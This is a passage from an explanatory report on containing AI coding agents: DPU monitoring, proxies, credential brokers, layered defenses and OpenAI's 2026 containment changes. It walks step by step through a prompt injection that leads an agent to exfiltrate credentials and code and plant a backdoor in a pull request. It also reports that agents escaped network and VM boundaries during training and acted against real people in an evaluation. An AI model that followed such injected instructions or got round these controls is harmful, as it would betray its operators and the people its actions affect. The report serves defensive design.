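| Sentry stops an agent within milliseconds | The time from the first harmful action to its detection, and the data sent before then |
| A server can run up to 20 percent more agents | The workload, and what NVIDIA compared it with |
| Detection is up to 1,000 times faster than software-only methods that install nothing on the host | The share of attacks detected and the number of false alarms |

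Whether Sentry acts before or after a request leaves matters more than how fast it acts. Over a 1 gigabit per second connection, a program can send about 600 KB in five milliseconds, and an access token fits in one packet. The proxy can block a request before any data leaves, but if Sentry quarantines the agent only after detecting the behavior, the token has already been sent.

Argus probably belongs to the second case. *vera bluefield 4 stx*, a page about a related NVIDIA storage product, says Argus inspects memory and reports to an outside security platform, while other services on the DPU can block file and network traffic. If Sentry divides the work the same way, its response to a threat that only Argus detects will depend on how fast that platform reacts.

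DOCA Tower is built on Envoy, an open-source proxy that companies often place between their own services. *Enforcing Application-Layer Policies in eBPF* (Brandner, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which proxies of this kind increased request delay by up to 185 percent and processor use by 41 to 92 percent. Those proxies did not run on a BlueField-4, so the numbers do not predict Sentry's performance. But they make NVIDIA's capacity claim plausible, because moving such a proxy to the DPU frees the main processor for agents. The delay would hardly matter to most agents, because a 185 percent increase on a five-millisecond request adds about nine milliseconds, while a model response often takes seconds.

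According to Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA überwacht NVIDIA*, it is unclear how reliably Sentry recognizes harmful behavior, and the result depends on the operator's rules as well as the hardware. The article also notes that NVIDIA supplies both the machine that runs the agents and the one that monitors them. The two run different software, so a flaw in one need not exist in the other, but a customer still relies on one company to find and fix flaws in both.

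Sentry's memory inspection also conflicts with confidential computing. Argus normally could not read a confidential VM's memory, so a company running its agents in such VMs would have to rely mainly on the proxy. Abdollahi and colleagues propose combining the two approaches by having a DPU take over the role of Airlock's second VM. A standard called TDISP lets a confidential VM verify a device and exchange data with it that the host cannot access. The DPU could then enforce file and network rules, hold the credentials and write the log. They have not built this version, and it would work only if the agent's VM had no other route to the outside.

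## Combining the layers: coverage, costs and shared failures

Few companies will run every layer at once, but applying them all to the coding example makes it easier to see which layers an attack encounters. Suppose the agent works in a disposable confidential VM. A second confidential VM runs the supervisor, with its policy engine, egress proxy and credential broker, and sends the log to an external ledger. The harness calls the model from outside the sandbox.

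An employee asks the agent to fix the failing cart test in acme/shop. The agent opens the documentation of a small library, where an attacker has hidden instructions to install a helper package, collect credentials and source code, and add a few lines to the fix.

### One prompt injection from start to finish

No access rule blocks the page containing the injection, because the agent needs to read documentation. The trusted execution environment runs a hijacked agent like any other, and its attestation report stays valid. The agent's training or a detector might stop the attack at this point, but this example assumes that both fail.

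The attacker published the helper package on the public registry, so the download succeeds unless the company's mirror holds only reviewed packages. The egress proxy would have refused a download from a private server. During installation, the package runs its own code and takes full control of the guest's kernel. The virtual machine then contains it. The host's files are not in the guest, a network scan finds only the proxy, and the policy is in the other virtual machine.

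The package searches for the repository token and finds a placeholder. When it tries to post the placeholder in a comment on the repository service, the proxy blocks the request and records the attempt.

The source code is harder to protect because the agent has to read it. The proxy refuses the package's upload to an unfamiliar site. The package then tries to upload the code to the attacker's account on the repository service, which is an approved destination, but the broker refuses any token except its own placeholder. An attacker could still get the code out by finding a part of the request that neither component checks, so the layers only limit this theft.

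The policy engine denies the agent's attempt to merge its own pull request, and it would ask the employee about any change to the release workflow. The extra lines, which make the shop accept a discount code that the attacker knows, trigger neither rule. They are in the file the agent was asked to repair. The agent pushes them to its own branch and opens a pull request that mentions only the test. Every layer permits this because opening pull requests is the agent's job, so the reviewer has to notice the lines.

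When the job ends, the company deletes the virtual machine, including the package and anything it left running. The log survives, but it can help the reviewer only if somebody reads it before merging. Refused connections are weak evidence of an attack because they are also common in ordinary work. A request to the repository service that contains a stranger's token is stronger evidence, since this should almost never happen in honest work. The company could automatically hold back the pull request of any job whose log shows such a request until somebody has examined it closely. This adds little work and lets the other layers help somewhat against the one harm they cannot block.

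### Adversaries and layers

Each row of the table rates every layer on its own against one aim. "Prevents" assumes the layer has no flaw and the operator has configured it properly. "Limits" means the layer reduces the chance of success or the damage.

| Adversary and aim | MicroVM | Disposable environment | TEE | Credential broker | Network rules | Policy checks | Separate supervisor and log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
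| Injected text: copy the repository token | No effect | No effect | No effect | Prevents | Limits | Limits | Limits |
| Injected text: copy the source code | No effect | No effect | No effect | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits |
| Injected text: submit harmful code for review | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | Limits | Limits |
| Mistaken agent: delete files elsewhere on the host | Prevents | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | Limits | No effect |
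| Malicious package: stay and attack the next job | No effect | Prevents | No effect | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits |
| Agent that controls its guest: switch off the checks | No effect | Limits | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | Prevents |
| Neighboring tenant: read data leaked by a shared processor | No effect | Limits | No effect | Limits | No effect | No effect | No effect |
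| Intruder in the cloud provider's systems: read the agent's memory | No effect | No effect | Prevents | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Cloud technician with physical access: read the agent's memory | No effect | No effect | Limits | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |

No row of the table contains "prevents" twice. The seven layers mostly cover different threats, so a company that has all of them may still have no backup if one fails. For example, if the broker leaks a token, a trusted execution environment does nothing to contain the leak. To get a backup, a company has to add a second layer against the same threat, such as network rules at both the sandbox and the surrounding cluster.

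### How much a second layer adds

Suppose each of two such layers lets through one attempt in 100. If their failures are independent, both fail together in one attempt in 10,000. Now suppose a tenth of each layer's failures come from one shared cause, such as a stolen administrator password. That cause defeats both layers in one attempt in 1,000. In the remaining attempts, each layer still fails about 0.9 percent of the time for reasons of its own, so

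*P(both fail) = 0.001 + 0.999 × (0.009 / 0.999)² ≈ 0.00108*

or about one attempt in 925. The shared tenth makes a joint failure almost 11 times as likely. Starting from there, the company could try to improve the result in several ways:

| Arrangement | Attempts that get past every layer |
|---|---|
| Two independent layers | 1 in 10,000 |
| Two layers with a tenth of failures shared | 1 in 925 |
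| Two layers, after halving each one's separate failures | 1 in 980 |
| Three layers, all with the same shared cause | 1 in 999 |
| Two layers, after halving the shared cause | 1 in 1,721 |

Improving both layers or buying a third barely helps, while halving the shared cause prevents almost half of the breaches.

The one-tenth share is an assumption, and few companies could measure the real one. The calculation also assumes that earlier attempts do not affect the odds of later ones. An attacker who makes 1,000 attempts would then have about a 10 percent chance of success against the independent layers and a 66 percent chance against the layers with a shared cause of failure. But a misconfiguration stays in place between attempts, so a capable agent that can search for hours will probably find it.

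OpenAI concluded from the Hugging Face incident that every security goal needs several overlapping, independent controls, and that companies should expect agents to attack those controls. It also warns that several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks can create gaps. Two layers that were independent when designed may therefore be able to fail from the same cause a month later.

Some shared causes of failure are easy to miss in a diagram that shows each layer as a separate box. An administrator account that can edit the network rules, change the policy and delete the log is a single point of failure for all three. A container, Landlock's file rules and a firewall rule on the same machine all depend on one kernel, so a serious flaw in it disables all three. If one configuration file lists both the permitted folders and the permitted destinations, a careless edit can loosen both restrictions.

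The proxy is an especially tempting place to combine functions. Ghosh's proxy enforces the allowlist, holds the real tokens and removes secrets from responses, so one flaw in it could defeat several protections. A separate firewall that lets the proxy connect only to approved services would preserve some network protection if the proxy failed.

Supporting services can also be a shared cause of failure. OpenAI kept a few connections from its training systems open for metrics, logging and authentication. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the company's red-teaming agents, which attack its systems to find weaknesses, found vulnerabilities in almost all of these services. A log collector that every sandbox can reach therefore needs the same defenses as a package mirror.

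### OpenAI's containment changes in autumn 2026

OpenAI has since rebuilt its research environment to remove such single points of failure. The aim, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), is that compromising one workload or supporting service must not by itself give access to the internet or to other internal networks. The company removed potentially vulnerable shared services and reduced standing privileges, which are permissions that an account keeps even when it isn't using them.

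On September 20 OpenAI paused frontier training to strengthen containment further, and it resumed on October 1. Agents had got past earlier network and virtual-machine boundaries, in some cases during tests that OpenAI itself had set up. The new arrangement has four main parts:

- **No live internet.** OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access and intends to continue until better safeguards justify restoring it.
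- **Cached web content.** According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, agents practice browsing in an "offline world" of indexed and cached pages. They can communicate only with agents that have authorization.
- **Two independent blocking layers.** Besides the separate network controls at the sandbox and the cluster, virtual machines isolate the agents' code from the underlying computers.
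- **Continued testing.** OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes teams of its strongest models that keep trying to reach the internet, escape their boundaries or contact agents they should be isolated from.

In the first large round of tests, the agents found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from OpenAI's monitors, according to a company summary quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). This does not show that no route exists, and the result is partly due to the monitors. OpenAI was also testing its own system. Even so, a sustained attack by capable agents is better evidence than a design review, and the company has reserved computing power to keep repeating it.

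OpenAI has made this testing part of its safety cases. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes a safety case as a structured, evidence-based argument about risk, and acknowledges that matching the rigor of aviation safety cases is still an aspiration. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, two of the proposed guidelines are that developers should test every service a model can access during training, including the web cache, and keep agents' transcripts in storage that nobody can alter.

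These measures are expensive. In August, OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the model activity it covers. A significant number of workloads for OpenAI's most capable models were still on hold then because they had not met the new requirements.

The UK's AI Security Institute made similar changes after agents in one of its cyber evaluations acted against real people. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AI Security Institute, 2026) explains that the institute had given the agents internet access to mimic the tools available to a real attacker. The institute paused its highest-risk tests, tightened internet access and added live monitoring before resuming most of its work.

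Training environments differ from customer products. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* notes that models in development may not have completed their safety training. Customers' agents also need live services, since an agent cannot book a flight on a cached page. OpenAI therefore relies more on sandboxing and monitoring during training, while the model's own alignment and other system-level controls become more important in deployment. A company with a coding agent can adopt the independent layers and repeated tests almost unchanged, but its agent will usually need some live connections.

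### What official and practitioner guidance recommends

The main guidance on agent security comes from different kinds of organization. NVIDIA's AI Red Team attacks agents and reports which controls hindered the attacks. OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of common software flaws, catalogs risks. National cybersecurity agencies advise organizations on whether and how to adopt agents.

NVIDIA's January 2026 list is the most practical for a developer's machine. Besides mandatory limits on outgoing traffic and file writes, it recommends a credential broker and regular replacement of the sandbox. NVIDIA's red team also wants a new approval for each exception. If an employee lets an agent edit a shell's startup file once, the agent must ask again before the next edit, because an attacker could otherwise reuse the permission.

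The same team's later advice, NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, instead starts with controlling who may talk to the agent. It is based mostly on agents that employees reach through chat. Several of these agents held one user's credentials but answered anyone authorized on the internal network. Strict network rules made the testers' attacks slower and less reliable, but the testers could often still get the agent to reveal credentials in its chat replies, which those rules did not cover. Keeping secrets out of the agent's reach would have prevented this.

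*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) announced OWASP's list of AI agent risks in December 2025. The first entries, summarized in TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*, include hijacked goals, misused tools, abused privileges, compromised suppliers and unexpected code execution. These largely match the threats that sandboxes, brokers and policies address. Isolation does much less about faults that spread from agent to agent and agents that exploit people's trust, which are among the later entries that Auth0 summarizes.

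OWASP also proposes "least agency", which Aikido explains as giving an agent only the autonomy it needs for a safe, bounded task. Least privilege would let the coding agent open a pull request but not merge it. Least agency might also require it to show the employee its plan before changing any code.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, gives the most cautious advice. It says organizations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never grant them broad access. In one scenario, a purchasing agent has access to payments, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool the agent uses, inherits the agent's authority and approves payments, while the logs show a trusted agent doing its normal work. TinyFish quotes the guidance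 as putting "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains".

NIST's work on agent identity is unfinished, so there is less to compare so far, but NIST's older zero trust guidance applies to agents' networks.

NVIDIA and the agencies agree on least privilege, short-lived or well-protected credentials, and fresh checks. The agencies warn that an attacker can exploit a permission that the system checked only at startup, and NVIDIA's rule on repeated approvals addresses the same weakness. Both also consider containment necessary even if the model usually behaves well.

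NVIDIA and the agencies differ over which harms to cover. NVIDIA's January list leaves the user to deal with inaccurate or manipulated output, so a company could follow every item and still merge the hidden discount code. The agencies count misleading behavior and misunderstood goals as risks. They also question whether an organization should use an agent at all, while NVIDIA assumes it will.

Taken literally, the agencies' advice would keep a coding agent out of any repository with confidential supplier prices. Many companies will find that too strict, but the advice is sound for irreversible actions, such as sending money or publishing a release. For other actions, NVIDIA's controls make a good configuration checklist, and OWASP's list can help a company find threats that the checklist omits.

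### Combinations for three deployments

A developer's laptop, a service with many customers and a regulated firm that distrusts its cloud operator face different adversaries. Each can leave out some layers:

| Layer | Developer's laptop | Service with many customers | Regulated firm in an untrusted cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | MicroVM with a copy of the project | One microVM per job, with no processor core shared between customers | Separate confidential VMs for the agent and the supervisor |
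| Lifetime | One day at most | One job | One job |
| Credentials | Broker on the host | Separate broker and token store for each customer | Broker in the supervisor's VM, which receives secrets only after attestation |
| Network | Short allowlist, with questions for exceptions | One segment per sandbox, with blocking at the sandbox and the cluster | The same, with the inspecting proxy in the supervisor's VM |
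| Log | Copy on a company server | Storage that the service's administrators cannot alter | Ledger run by a different company |
| Main cost | The developer's time | Idle computing capacity | Specialist engineering |

On the laptop, the developer already controls the host, so a trusted execution environment would add little. The main dangers are injected text and files that other programs will run. NVIDIA gives the example of replacing virtual machines weekly, but replacing them more often is safer. At 20 tasks a day, a compromise exposes an average of 50.5 tasks if the developer replaces the environment every five working days, and 10.5 if they replace it daily.

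The main drawback is interruption. The developer has to review the patch before copying it back, answer questions about new destinations and sometimes wait for a missing library. A company can reduce these interruptions by preparing an image and an allowlist for each project, but it should not let the agent edit its own settings to avoid them.

In a service with many customers, any customer may attack the others, so separate kernels and single-use environments are essential. The service also has to pay for idle capacity. If eight jobs arrive per second and each environment takes 60 seconds to prepare, an average of 480 environments will be in preparation at any time, occupying 480 GB of memory at 1 GB each. Snapshots greatly reduce this, but each copy must get its own secrets and random numbers. Keeping customers off each other's processor cores leaves more capacity idle.

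The largest shared cause of failure in such a service is often an administrator account that controls every customer's sandbox. Dividing customers among several clusters, each with its own administrator accounts and signing keys, limits how many customers one stolen password exposes. It also makes updates slower and more expensive, because engineers must repeat each change in every cluster.

The regulated firm should first consider using its own servers, which removes the cloud operator from its list of adversaries. If it has to use the cloud, it needs the two confidential VMs and, if its prompts are sensitive, a model on a confidential GPU. Its log should go to a different company, since a ledger run by the cloud operator would have the same administrator as the VMs.

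No product yet provides everything this firm needs. Airlock is a prototype designed for processors its developers could not buy. On ordinary confidential VMs, the agent still exchanges network and disk data with the host through unprotected memory. A hijacked agent could use that memory to pass secrets to a hostile operator, bypassing the supervisor. A firm that cannot accept this risk should keep its most sensitive repositories out of the cloud.

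The slowdown, 11 percent in Airlock's tests, matters less than the cost of the staff who maintain the system. A firm that patches weekly, for example, also has to update its list of approved measurements every week, and if it forgets, its agents cannot start work.
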